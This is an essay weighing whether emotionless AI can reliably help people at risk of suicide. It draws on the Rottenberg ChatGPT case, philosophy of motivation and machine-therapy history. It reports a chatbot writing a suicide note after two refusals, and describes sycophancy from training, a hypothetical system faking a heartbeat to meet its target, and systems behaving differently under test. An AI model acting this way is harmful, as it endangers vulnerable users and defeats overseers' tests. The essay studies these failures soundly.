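# Whether AI systems without feelings can be motivated to help people at risk

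## What motivates a helper, and how the question reached machines

People who protect others from serious harm, such as counsellors, nurses, crisis-line volunteers and relatives, act partly because of what they feel. They worry about the person, fear what may happen, and would feel guilty if they did nothing. A chatbot may feel none of this. Philosophers, clinicians and AI researchers disagree about whether anyone can rely on a system without feelings to protect a person at risk, meaning someone who may soon seriously harm themselves or come to serious harm. They also disagree about whether something other than feeling could motivate the same protection. The question is what follows if AI systems are not conscious, so it can be considered without settling whether they are.

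### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a public health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. For months she had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for recipes, cover letters and puppy names, and also as a therapist. She used a prompt popular on Reddit that told it to play a therapist named Harry. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, learned of this only months after the death, when Sophie's best friend asked to see Sophie's laptop and found a log of nearly 1,800 pages.

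Much of what Harry wrote was standard advice. When Rottenberg disclosed suicidal thoughts, Harry called her brave and set out six steps, including seeing a therapist, considering medication, writing a safety plan with emergency contacts, and calling 988, the American crisis line. According to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, her prompt had told it not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private. Reiley granted that Harry said many of the right things in a New York Times essay, excerpted on the blog Up@dawn 2.0 as *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025). But the chatbot also answered questions about medication as though it were a qualified clinician, and after twice refusing to write her suicide note, it wrote one when she asked a third time.

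The chatbot never carried out a risk assessment, the direct questions a therapist asks to judge how likely someone is to attempt suicide. It also did not challenge Rottenberg's harsh judgment of herself or explore why she was unwilling to confide in her therapist. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention charity, read the log for NPR. She thought the chatbot had answered Rottenberg's requests but missed her state of mind, including the shame throughout her messages.

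Rottenberg had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal because she had not said so. Her parents, who had taken her in and found the therapist, did not know either, and nor did her best friend. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself. The NPR correspondent Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, reports that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but thinks her daughter would have said more of this to real people without the chatbot. Nobody can check that, and without the chatbot Rottenberg may also have told no one.

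The case cannot show that a lack of care made the difference, although it is often told as a story about a machine that did not care, and may be one. This is because no one in it both felt for Rottenberg and had the information. The chatbot had the information and presumably no feeling, but it also had no way to reach a parent or a doctor.

However, being unable to contact anyone outside the conversation does not excuse everything the chatbot did. It could still have asked why she was hiding this from her therapist, or refused the note a third time.

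Rottenberg may have confided in the chatbot partly because she could not hurt or disappoint it, as she could her family. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that many people now feel they are a burden to others, and that a chatbot is free, always available and does not judge. Reiley wrote in her essay that the chatbot had catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst and pretend she was doing better than she was. If Rottenberg did dread hurting her family, the feelings that would have made her parents act also helped keep her from telling them.

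Transluce, an AI evaluation group, reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much more safely to users in obvious crisis than 2024 models did. In May 2026, fifteen months after Rottenberg's death, OpenAI also gave ChatGPT a limited means of escalation, which is passing a case to someone who can act in the world. The feature, called Trusted Contact, lets a user name a person in advance, who must agree to the role. If the system later detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, it urges the user to reach out to the contact, and a small team at OpenAI reviews the conversation. If the reviewers see a serious safety concern, they send the contact a brief notice without any details of the chat. In September, an NPR producer looking for the feature set up a new account and saw no mention of it (NPR, 2026). ChatGPT can't notify anyone if the user hasn't set up the feature. A human therapist who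 knew what Harry was told would have had to consider breaking confidentiality, even if her client had not agreed in advance.

### Noticing, being disposed to act, and feeling moved

"Caring" covers three things, and each can occur without the others. A helper has to notice the danger from what the person says, does and leaves unsaid. The helper also has to be dependably disposed to act on it, even late in a shift, when the person asks them not to, or on the third request. Human helpers usually feel moved as well; for example, their stomach drops and they cannot stop thinking about the danger.

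Noticing that someone needs help, feeling moved by it, and having a dependable disposition to help can each occur without the others. A sprinkler system detects heat and releases water without feeling anything. A bystander at an accident may see what is wrong, feel sick with horror, and stand still. A nurse at the end of a double shift may be too numb to feel much and still do every check on the list. The disagreement about machines is largely over whether a helper needs to feel moved, or whether feeling moved is only how human beings usually develop a dependable disposition to help.

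The distinction also helps sort failures. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases in which the company's filters failed to notice content they should have blocked, usually because the classifier, a program that sorts messages by risk, had rated it as less severe than it was. The post also describes work on safeguards that become unreliable in long conversations, which looks more like a failure of disposition. Harry's third answer about the note also seems to be a failure of disposition, since the two refusals suggest that the system had recognized the request for what it was.

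Affect is felt emotion and mood, the part of mental life that feels good or bad. It is distinct from understanding what another person is going through. Suppose a counsellor is seeing a young man who has cancelled two appointments and now says, in a flat voice, that he is fine. The alarm she feels on hearing this is affect, but she could work out that he has probably lost hope without feeling any alarm.

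Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels without sharing the feeling. Affective empathy is partly sharing it, as when a client begins to cry and the counsellor's throat tightens. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) review the rival definitions of empathy in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* and find that most accounts keep these two apart. One reason is clinical evidence that some people are poor at judging what others know or believe but have normal emotional responses to them, while other people show the reverse pattern. Another is that the two kinds of empathy draw on different brain networks. There is also no sharp line between affective empathy and emotional contagion, in which a person catches another's mood without registering whose mood it is. A counsellor who catches a client's panic may be less helpful than one who stays calm.

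Concern is wanting another person to be well for that person's own sake, which is different from both kinds of empathy. If the counsellor has concern, she wants the young man to get through the weekend even if she will never learn whether he did. Schaich Borg and Read call this motivated empathy, and they note that many researchers treat it separately because people can understand someone's distress, and even feel it, without wanting to help. A torturer, for example, can use cognitive empathy to cause pain. If the young man really is fine, the counsellor's worry was mistaken, but it was still concern.

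Guilt and shame are both feelings that helpers have about themselves. Guilt is the painful sense of having done something wrong, and it tends to prompt repair. Say the counsellor realises on Tuesday night that she let the session end without asking about suicide. If she feels guilt, she thinks about the omission and rings her client on Wednesday morning. Shame is the painful sense of being a bad or diminished person in one's own or others' eyes. If she feels shame, she thinks about what sort of counsellor would forget to ask, and she may keep the omission from her supervisor. Clients feel guilt and shame too. Reiley thinks her daughter, who had always been successful, was deeply ashamed of falling apart, and that kind of shame is a good reason to say nothing to a therapist.

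### Why knowing is not enough

The best-known philosophical account of motivation comes from David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. The modern version explains an action by a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will help bring it about. The counsellor rings the young man because she wants him to be safe and believes that a call will make this likelier. On this account, she needs the belief to know how to act on her desire, but the belief alone would not move her to call.

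Believing that the young man is in danger is not enough to motivate someone to help him. The counsellor believes it and picks up the telephone. An insurance assessor reading the file may believe it on the same evidence and merely write it down. A former friend who hates him may also believe it and be pleased. None of the three is mistaken about the facts, but they respond differently because they want different things.

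Thomas Nagel disagreed in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that recognising another person's need can itself move someone to help. We can still say that the helper "wanted" the other person to be safe, but on his view this only means that recognising the need moved her. Critics usually reply that burnt-out or hostile people recognise need and stay unmoved, so something must differ between them and the person who helps. Nagel can answer that people who stay unmoved have in some way failed to take in what they recognise, and philosophers have not settled the matter.

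Both views have similar practical implications for machines. A system that labels a message "high risk" has at most the belief. The same label could trigger a crisis-line number, a targeted advertisement or nothing. To help, the system also needs something that plays the role of the counsellor's wish for his safety. The bare belief-desire account leaves open whether that something must be felt.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

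A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and have it predict each next piece in an enormous quantity of writing. After each batch, they adjust the numbers slightly so that the correct piece would have received a higher probability. (They minimize the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece, which penalizes confident mistakes far more than hesitant ones.) To predict how a talk between a frightened caller and a crisis worker will continue, the model has to capture a good deal about how frightened people speak and what crisis workers do. At this stage, however, it only predicts text, and it will produce a cruel reply or a kind one depending on the text it starts from.

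Post-training, the later stage, turns the text predictor into an assistant with a set character. Developers give the model example conversations to imitate. Then people, or other models, score its candidate replies, and developers adjust the model's numbers again to make high-scoring replies more likely. For conversations about mental health, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes written guides to ideal and undesired behaviour and the help of more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal replies while others rated the model's. Those clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, so the target is partly in dispute. The resulting "assistant" character is polite, helpful and ready to follow instructions. A user can get it to play another character with a few lines of text, as Rottenberg did with Harry. The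 scoring can also teach sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and please the user, because people often give good marks to replies that agree with them.

If anything in ChatGPT functions like the counsellor's wish, it came mostly from this scoring, since no engineer directly programmed in a desire for users to be safe. The training made certain replies more likely in certain contexts, and a disposition acquired this way may hold in some conversations and fail in others.

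### Colby, ELIZA and Weizenbaum

People were already arguing about machine therapists in the 1960s. In 1966 Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, and two colleagues published *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*, which described a program that could carry on a psychotherapeutic dialogue by typewriter. Colby argued that mental hospitals were short of therapists and that one shared computer might handle several hundred patients an hour, while human therapists designed and oversaw the system. The proposal assumed that a therapist is an information processor who follows decision rules tied to short-range and long-range goals. On that view, the therapist's feelings are not obviously part of the treatment.

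In the same year Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published a description of ELIZA, a program for conversation in typed English. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, split the sentence around it, changed words such as "my" to "your", and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If it found no keyword, it produced something like "please go on". Its most famous script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected clients' statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose the role because such a therapist can plausibly appear to know almost nothing about the world. The program could not detect danger, and would have turned a statement of despair into a question by the same rules it applied to a remark about the weather.

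People confided in it all the same. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Her request alarmed him, and so did the psychiatrists who took the program for the start of automated treatment. He set out his objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), with Colby's paper as a main target. He had thought it obvious that someone helping another person with emotional troubles must take part in that person's experience of them and come to understand them largely through empathy. He also held that there are things computers ought not to do, whether or not they can be made to do them.

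These are different objections. The first is a claim about what makes therapy work, so evidence could count against it, for instance if patients got better with a program that took part in nothing. The second is about what people owe one another, so no such result would refute it. Colby's argument from scarcity challenges both, because for many patients the alternative to the machine was no therapist at all. Neither man had outcome data from patients in 1966, or had to consider a program that hundreds of millions of people would use.

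### How many people are involved

Most reporting still relies on an estimate OpenAI published in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The company warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can shift the numbers considerably. Its detection system can't catch a useful share of real cases without some false alarms, and it also misses some people, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

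Newer user counts are easier to find than a newer estimate of the percentage of users at risk. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of how many were at risk. From that count, NPR calculated a figure of over 1.35 million people a week. By September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reported more than one billion weekly users, which at the old rate would mean 1.5 million people at risk. This last figure is only a rough guide to the order of magnitude, because it assumes that the rate has not changed in a year when the models, the users and the detection methods all did.

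Surveys cover the much larger group of people who bring less serious problems to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, who most need a reliable helper, the share was almost half.

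Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from talking to people. In a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, reported in HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026), 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support, 27% within the previous month. The recent users were 50% more likely than the others to have asked friends for advice and 63% more likely to have turned to family, but no more likely to have seen a professional. If chatbots generally replaced talking with friends and family, one would expect the recent users to have had fewer such conversations. But they were also more than twice as likely to have significant symptoms of depression, and people in distress may look for help everywhere at once. The survey also didn't measure how much people told their families. Rottenberg was living with her parents and seeing a therapist,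 so she would presumably have counted as having plenty of support.

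## The case that care requires feeling

Weizenbaum thought that a helper must take part in the other person's troubles, and many philosophers and clinicians have since agreed. They often defend three claims together. The constitutive claim is that caring about someone is a felt attitude, so a system that feels nothing does not care, whatever it does. The perceptual claim is that feeling shows a helper what matters in what another person says. The motivational claim is that feeling makes a helper act and makes her hard to dissuade.

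To see how these differ, suppose the young man with the flat voice tells his counsellor that his family would manage better without him. She asks what he means, and he says, "Forget it, I'm fine." She can ask him directly whether he is thinking about suicide, or she can take him at his word and move on.

### Care as a felt attitude

The slogan for this view comes from the philosopher John Haugeland's "Understanding Natural Language" (1979): "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote a famous early language program and later became a critic of the field, discussed the same idea in his Boston Review essay "Machines of Caring Grace" (2024). In *What's up with AI* (2025), he listed ten candidates for what distinguishes humans from computers, including consciousness, understanding and desire, and added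 his own, care.

Winograd borrows his account of care from the philosopher B. Scot Rousse and the mathematician David Spivak, who follow Martin Heidegger in treating care as the way people find themselves already involved with things that matter to them. On this account, nobody can write care down as a list of values and give it to a machine. Rousse (2025), in *Language, Technology, & Care*, adds that care is "not simply a feeling of affection". A nurse may care about her patients all night without feeling much about any of them at a given moment. These writers therefore don't equate care with affect, although they would presumably expect someone who cares to feel something when things go badly.

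*How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care*, a paper on psychiatry, argues that human therapists can care for others but machines cannot, because care depends on a relationship between embodied people. Sarner (2026), a psychotherapist in Britain's National Health Service, calls AI therapy "a masquerade of care". However, *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Anyone who says that AI cannot be empathic because it cannot feel is therefore holding it to a stricter standard than clinicians normally use.

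Even if the constitutive claim is true, it has little bearing on whether a helper will act. If the counsellor asks the young man about suicide out of habit, feeling nothing, then on that claim she doesn't care about him at that moment, but she still asks. A machine that asked every such client would be uncaring in the same sense, and people could rely on it to ask. It may matter to the young man that somebody feels something for him, but that is a separate question. Winograd doesn't need machines to care either. In a passage that Rousse quotes from "Machines of Caring Grace", he says the task is to work out how to build systems "supportive of human concern and care".

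Only the perceptual and motivational claims, then, give a reason to think that a system without feelings would be less reliable.

### Feeling as a way of noticing

Haugeland's line, which people quote as a remark about caring, comes from an argument about understanding language. Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes on the essay, gives his main example. A dog frightened his friend's pet rat, which ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. "Very sheepishly", she let down her jeans in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some closer to "stupid" and others to "bashful", and a translator can choose correctly only by seeing that the incident was embarrassing. Haugeland thought only a being with a sense of self that events can injure or compromise could see this. He said the same of guilt and shame. He called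 the general point existential holism, meaning that to understand some remarks, listeners have to draw on their own sense of who they are and what could diminish them.

If he was right, a chatbot would do worst with people at risk, because so much of what they say involves shame. The psychologist who read Rottenberg's log for NPR thought the chatbot had missed the shame.

However, Haugeland also proposed language as a good test of machine intelligence, partly because the results would be clear. The test is whether a machine given a text can answer the questions a competent person could answer from it. Language models now translate anecdotes like the one about the rat and explain why they are funny, which counts against his argument by the test he proposed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* had already objected that a system could simulate ego involvement (a personal stake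 in how one appears) without having any. Haugeland's defenders can reply that a good translation does not show real understanding. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues along these lines that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. But if a machine can pass every test and still not "understand", the thesis no longer predicts that it will miss the young man's hint.

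Therapists make a more specific version of the perceptual claim about countertransference, the therapist's own emotional reaction to a client. Freud treated it mainly as interference that the analyst should overcome, but in 1950 the psychoanalyst Paula Heimann argued that analysts could use it as an instrument, and many therapists now treat it as information about the client. When a therapist notices a reaction such as boredom, irritation or dread, she asks herself whether it comes from her own life or from something the client is doing. If it seems to come from the client, she uses it to guess his state of mind and checks the guess by asking him.

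When a young man tells his counsellor he is fine, she may notice that she feels more relieved than his answer warrants. She realises that she was frightened, and that he may have seen this and be trying to spare her. Her reaction proves nothing about him, but it gives her a good reason to ask again. Rahsepar Meadi, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Does a lack of emotions make chatbots unfit to be psychotherapists?*, argue that a chatbot without emotions can have no affective empathy and cannot use countertransference, as this counsellor does.

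Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather extend the point to medicine generally in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021). They describe clinical empathy as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment is like for a particular patient. A doctor who resonates with a patient's shifts of mood is moved to imagine his situation, and her attention goes to the part of his story that matters. She does not infer his feelings by observing his face and recalling when her own looked like that. They argue that a machine can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply the result to the real one by some rule of inference.

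Still, apart from her own history, what caused the counsellor's unease was the young man's behaviour, such as the remark about his family, the flat voice and the quick retraction. A system that picked up the same cues could become suspicious without becoming uneasy. A language model learns patterns that nobody has listed, so it doesn't need a full list of the cues she responded to, which defenders may say she could never give. The lack of a list would be a serious obstacle for a programmer writing rules by hand, as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA. In a text conversation, neither the system nor a human helper can hear the voice.

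Feeling also guides some human helpers better than others. *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reviewed 101 articles, of which 29 raised empathy or a lack of humanness. One group of researchers in the review conceded that AI might lack clinicians' ability to sense something hard to name in a patient. They added that not all clinicians have this ability, and that AI might reduce the variation between them. Researchers can test whether a given system misses hints that a helper with feelings would catch.

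### Feeling as what keeps a helper going

A helper can notice that someone is in danger and still do nothing. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* predicts that AI will recognise emotions well, perhaps better than people do, but says that current systems lack both affective empathy and concern. The lack of concern is more worrying for people at risk, as Harry's third answer about the note suggests.

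The motivational argument runs as follows:

1. People in danger often give a helper reasons to stop, such as "Forget it, I'm fine."
2. Knowing about the danger is not enough to make a helper hold out against such reasons dependably. She also needs a motive that does not give way to them.
3. In human helpers, affect supplies this motive.
4. Nothing other than affect could supply it.
5. Chatbots have no affect.
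6. Therefore nobody can depend on a chatbot to hold out.

Most clinicians would agree that people at risk give helpers reasons to stop helping. Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients first gave their doctors emotional hints, and disclosed more only when they sensed that the doctor was attuned to them. A patient whose doctor misses the hint may well take it back. A chatbot is probably under more pressure to stop than a counsellor, because its developers have trained it to follow instructions, which include "forget it".

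The claim that knowledge isn't enough comes from Hume. Even someone who prefers Nagel's view can accept that people often know about a danger and do nothing. The difficulty is that "motive" can mean two things. If a motive is by definition something felt, only affect can supply one, but the counsellor may not need one. Her clinic might require her to ask directly about suicide whenever someone hints at it, and she might follow that rule on a day when she feels nothing. If a motive is anything that dependably keeps her asking, she does need one, but the claim that only affect can supply it still needs an argument.

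Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, gives the fullest account of how affect would keep the counsellor asking. Feeling and care, he writes, are "insistent and hard to fake, by design". Someone who fails to call a friend in need will feel it, and can stop the feeling only by changing something in the world. If she puts off the call too long, she wakes in the night in a cold sweat. On this account, the counsellor gains little by changing the subject, because the young man's remark would still trouble her at home, and that would be worse than the discomfort of asking him about it.

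In *Skin in the Game*, the psychoanalyst Karyne Messina makes a similar point about felt stakes, meaning what a helper stands to feel or lose depending on how the other person fares. She writes that an analyst's attention matters because it takes something from her, whereas nothing happens to a chatbot when it misunderstands a patient. It does not fear abandonment, suffer exhaustion or "register shame". If the counsellor moved on and the young man came to harm, she would have to live with having moved on.

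But the counsellor can also end her alarm by believing him when he says "I'm fine", so the same fear can lead her either to ask the question or to avoid it. A frightened helper has more reason than a calm one to accept that answer, because it brings relief. Spivak's signal is supposed to stop only when the world changes, yet people often quiet such signals by looking away, having a drink, or accepting the first reassurance they hear.

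Therapists know this well, and part of their training is learning to tolerate what they feel. Sarner quotes the psychoanalyst Wilfred Bion, who said that a session needs "two rather frightened people", one of them the analyst. He thought that unless both are afraid, they are probably only going over what everybody already knows. Bion seems to have meant fear of what they might discover, rather than fear for the patient's safety, and he wanted the analyst to bear it. Sarner concludes that a language model cannot be a therapist because it cannot be frightened. But she also says that the most valuable thing she offers is her capacity to feel together with her capacity to recognise what she cannot bear to feel, and she acquired the second through years of her own therapy.

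*What ChatGPT Gets Wrong About Therapy*, a therapist's post on the Blog of the APA (2026), describes a client who compulsively asks ChatGPT whether he was right to leave his former partner. It always reassures him, but the relief never lasts. In therapy he is learning to stay with the discomfort without rushing to get rid of it. A counsellor needs the same ability when a client tells her "forget it." Similarly, Quartz (2026) argues that a good clinician has learned to override the reflex that leads users to rate some chatbots as warm.

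Feeling may therefore motivate people to help, but they help steadily only if they have also learned not to act on every feeling. Defenders of the motivational argument can accept this and say that training only directs the motivation that feeling provides. Studies of human helpers can test how much of people's motivation to help comes from feeling.

Most people who hold this view take for granted that chatbots have no affect. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues explicitly state it as an assumption. Research on the internal states of language models could provide evidence for or against it.

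### From "in humans" to "in anything"

The conclusion would still follow without the premise about human helpers. That premise is there to make it believable that only affect could motivate help, and the whole argument depends on that claim. But the way humans do something is not normally the only way to do it. A house, for example, can stay warm without shivering or burning food as human bodies do.

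The step has a serious defence, which starts from another of Spivak's examples. Suppose someone puts a computer in charge of a patient and tells it that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Its owner can forbid this, but any list of rules and measurements leaves some cases out. A person who cared about the patient would rush to check on him if she learned what the computer had done. She has no perfect definition of success either, but she wants him to live, so she notices when a measurement no longer shows how he is doing.

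Suppose developers train a chatbot by scoring whether users say they feel better at the end of a conversation. Once the young man says "I'm fine", the chatbot has what it was trained to get, and the score gives it no reason to check whether he means it. The counsellor still has a reason to check, because she wants him to be safe and his saying he's fine doesn't make him safe.

Spivak argues that feeling does better than a score because evolution has tested it for a very long time. Organisms whose signals were wrong or easy to override died out. The survivors inherited signals that they cannot cancel at will and that usually stop when they deal with the cause. Anyone proposing a substitute for affect therefore faces a dilemma. If the system can satisfy its target with little effort, it will fail in cases that nobody foresaw. If it can't, and its attention keeps returning to the danger until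 the person is safe, then the danger seems to bother it, and someone who thinks care requires feeling can say that this already is affect.

This is the best argument for the step that I expect a critic to take seriously, but "bothers" is ambiguous. It could mean that the system feels something, or only that a signal persists and is hard to cancel. Such a signal would keep a helper asking even if no one felt it.

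Spivak himself says that all of this could in principle run on a computer. He bets that someone will eventually build what he calls "careputers", although he does not know how to specify the part that would make a machine want anything. If such a machine would count as having affect, then "chatbots have no affect" is true only of present systems.

The evolutionary explanation also fits some feelings better than others. It explains why hunger is hard to ignore and why parents wake when a baby cries. But the young man is not the counsellor's child, so natural selection gives much less reason to expect her worry about a client to last through a long week.

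Montemayor and colleagues argue that AI systems face an obstacle in principle to caring for people. To help a patient, a helper must separate what is relevant to the patient's need from much that is not. They argue that unless an intention to help guides this selection, the helper gets it right only by luck. In their view, AI systems lack the agency and motivation to form such an intention, so at best these systems can "accidentally" care for vulnerable people. The researchers compare them to psychopathic patients, who may read other people's emotions very well yet feel no remorse.

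"Accidentally" is too strong if it means by chance. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but it doesn't go off by chance when there is smoke. One possible reply is that training ties a chatbot's replies to high scores, which are only loosely tied to the patient's welfare, so any match between the two is luck. This is a real worry, which the heartbeat example also raises. It gives developers a reason to look for better training targets, but it doesn't show that none exist.

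The paper also concedes, surprisingly, that the person who gives empathy "needs no qualitative states", meaning states that there is something it is like to be in. Its objection concerns motivation and attention, and a note extends it to future machines that might be conscious. Its reason is that the right kind of engagement is essentially social and emotional, which the other side disputes. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object more generally that today's AI systems are the wrong measure of whether artificial empathy is possible.

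It is easier to defend the more modest premise that nobody has yet shown that anything in today's chatbots plays the role of affect. This premise supports only the conclusion that people should not depend on a chatbot to keep helping until someone has tested whether it will. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues reach a similarly limited conclusion. They see "reason to worry" that chatbots are more likely than human therapists to harm patients and less likely to benefit them, but they call for empirical research to find out, and they argue that even a well-founded worry would not rule out all use of chatbots. According to GGZ Totaal's *Mag een chatbot cliënten behandelen?*, when Rahsepar Meadi presented the issue at a Dutch congress on AI in mental health care, 51% of those present thought that a chatbot could not take the role of a therapist, and 49% saw possibilities.

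## The case that reliable help needs no feeling

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man who has always enjoyed helping people and then falls into a grief so deep that he no longer feels for anyone else. He still has the means to help people in distress, and he makes himself do it because he thinks he ought to. Kant adds a second man who bears his own pains patiently and by temperament feels little for anyone else's. He can help for the same reason.

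Kant's main point was that help given from duty has a moral worth that help given for the pleasure of it lacks. But he also thought duty was a steadier motive than sympathy. Sympathy produces the right act only when it happens to incline a person toward it, and it can vanish with a change of mood.

However, the grieving man in Kant's example still has feelings, because grief is a feeling. He lacks sympathy, and he learned to help people while he still enjoyed it. Kant also held that duty moves human beings through respect, a feeling he thought reason itself produces. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he told people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because compassion can do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. Kant's example therefore makes it plausible that a person can help without feeling sympathy at the time, but it doesn't show whether a being with no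 feelings at all could be moved to help.

### Wanting as a disposition

Whether help needs feeling depends on what it is to want something. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), agrees with Hume that action needs a desire as well as a belief, but he denies that a desire is a kind of feeling. On his account, to want an outcome is to be disposed to bring it about. This makes desires differ from beliefs when they don't match the world. If the counsellor learns that the young man she believed was safe is not, she should drop the belief, but her desire for him to be safe remains and disposes her to do something about it.

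The way people ordinarily talk about desire fits this view fairly well. A mother still wants her children to do well while she fills in a tax form and thinks only about the form. People also sometimes discover what they want by noticing what they keep doing.

If Smith is right, the motivational argument's premise that only feeling could motivate a helper is false. On his account, the motive is a pattern in what the helper would do, and whether she feels anything is a separate question.

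Other philosophers think this leaves out something essential. Galen Strawson links desire to dispositions to have feelings, such as pleasure at getting what one wants. Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't want music or news, and he gets nothing out of it. Quinn argued that this bare disposition gives him no reason to turn on radios, and some philosophers conclude that the missing element is affect. That may be so, but the example bears on whether his behaviour makes sense from his own point of view. He still turns the radios on, so someone who only needed them on could depend on him.

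A person at risk needs such a disposition to hold under pressure. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) reach a similar idea from political philosophy in *Artificial Persons*. They ask whether an AI system without sentience could count as a person in the sense of John Rawls, who required citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them. They argue that Rawls was worried about people who cooperate only while it suits them, because their compliance is fragile, whatever they feel. Acting from a principle therefore means keeping to it across a wide range of circumstances, including those where breaking it would be advantageous, rather than having a particular inner state. They treat attachment to other people in the same way, arguing that a robust disposition to weigh someone's flourishing could do in a machine what sentiment does in a human being.

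By this standard Harry, which gave in on Rottenberg's third request, acted in accordance with a principle but not from it. Researchers can check this without looking inside the system, by making the same request in hundreds of wordings, early and late in a conversation, and counting the refusals. They could never test a counsellor this way. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also doubt that today's systems have the capacities they describe, so they claim only that nothing rules such capacities out.

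They add that it would be unfair to ask machines to prove their motives when, as Kant said, people can't be certain even of their own. That seems right about proof. But people have long experience of how others act when tired, flattered or frightened, which gives them some basis for trusting a stranger on a crisis line. People have only a few years' experience with chatbots, which keep changing, so they have to rely much more on tests.

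### The philosophical Vulcan

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, David Chalmers describes a "philosophical Vulcan", a conscious being that perceives, thinks and acts but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. (The Vulcans in *Star Trek* do have emotions, which they have learned to control.) Chalmers invented philosophical Vulcans to argue against the view that only creatures with good or bad feelings matter morally. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

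Chalmers's argument requires Vulcans to have goals, and one he gives them is helping those around them. A Vulcan would not eat a good meal for enjoyment. But it could judge that someone's safety was important, and Chalmers thinks this judgment could motivate it to act.

Kant seems to have doubted that a being without feelings could be reliably helpful. In his lectures on metaphysics, quoted by Chalmers, he says that rational beings without pleasure and displeasure would know all objects "without being moved by them". On this view, a Vulcan counsellor would understand that her client was in danger but do nothing.

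Chalmers replies that a Vulcan already has the standard functional profile of desire if it believes a goal is worth pursuing and does what it thinks will achieve it. He points out that people do many mundane things without pleasure. He also cites research by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and others, which found that "wanting" and "liking" depend on different brain systems and that each can occur without the other.

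The neuroscience supports Chalmers less than it may seem to. It suggests that an animal can pursue something it doesn't enjoy, as when an addict craves a drug that no longer gives any pleasure. But craving is itself often unpleasant, and the evidence comes from creatures that have feelings. Chalmers has to show that because these creatures are sometimes motivated without affect, a being that never has affect could be motivated too. A defender of feeling can reply that motivation without feeling depends on other occasions when feeling is present. Someone may lock the door every night without feeling afraid, but only because burglars once frightened her.

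No actual Vulcan exists, so observing one can't settle the question. The nearest case Chalmers mentions is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but has many pleasant experiences. Whether psychopathy or autism can serve as a test depends on the research on human helpers.

A chatbot may also lack the consciousness that Vulcans have. Some philosophers hold that conscious experience that presents reasons for acting is what counts, at least for moral status, whether or not it is pleasant or painful. For them, a helpful Vulcan would not be much of a precedent for an unconscious machine. However, Chalmers's main reply appeals to what beliefs and goals do, and he notes that on a standard functionalist account even beings without consciousness could have desires of this kind. If that account is right, the Vulcan's ability to help the client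 doesn't depend on being conscious.

### Is principle a safer guide than emotion?

A stronger claim is that a helper without feelings might be more reliable than one with them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) brings together eight researchers and commentators who defend work on machines that make ethical decisions. Two of them, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, write that people often get carried away by their feelings and behave badly. They think it is better to follow a principle than to be "subject to the whims of emotion", and they don't want ethical robots to have emotions. But such a robot must be able to recognise the feelings of the people around it and respond to them properly.

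The Andersons were developing a robot to assist elderly people at home. It continually weighs duties such as respecting the patient's autonomy, preventing harm and following the doctor's instructions. In one example they discuss, a patient asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has asked to be told about heavy drinking, because it may be a sign of depression, the robot should refuse and contact the doctor. It would do so because of its duties, without any worry about the patient.

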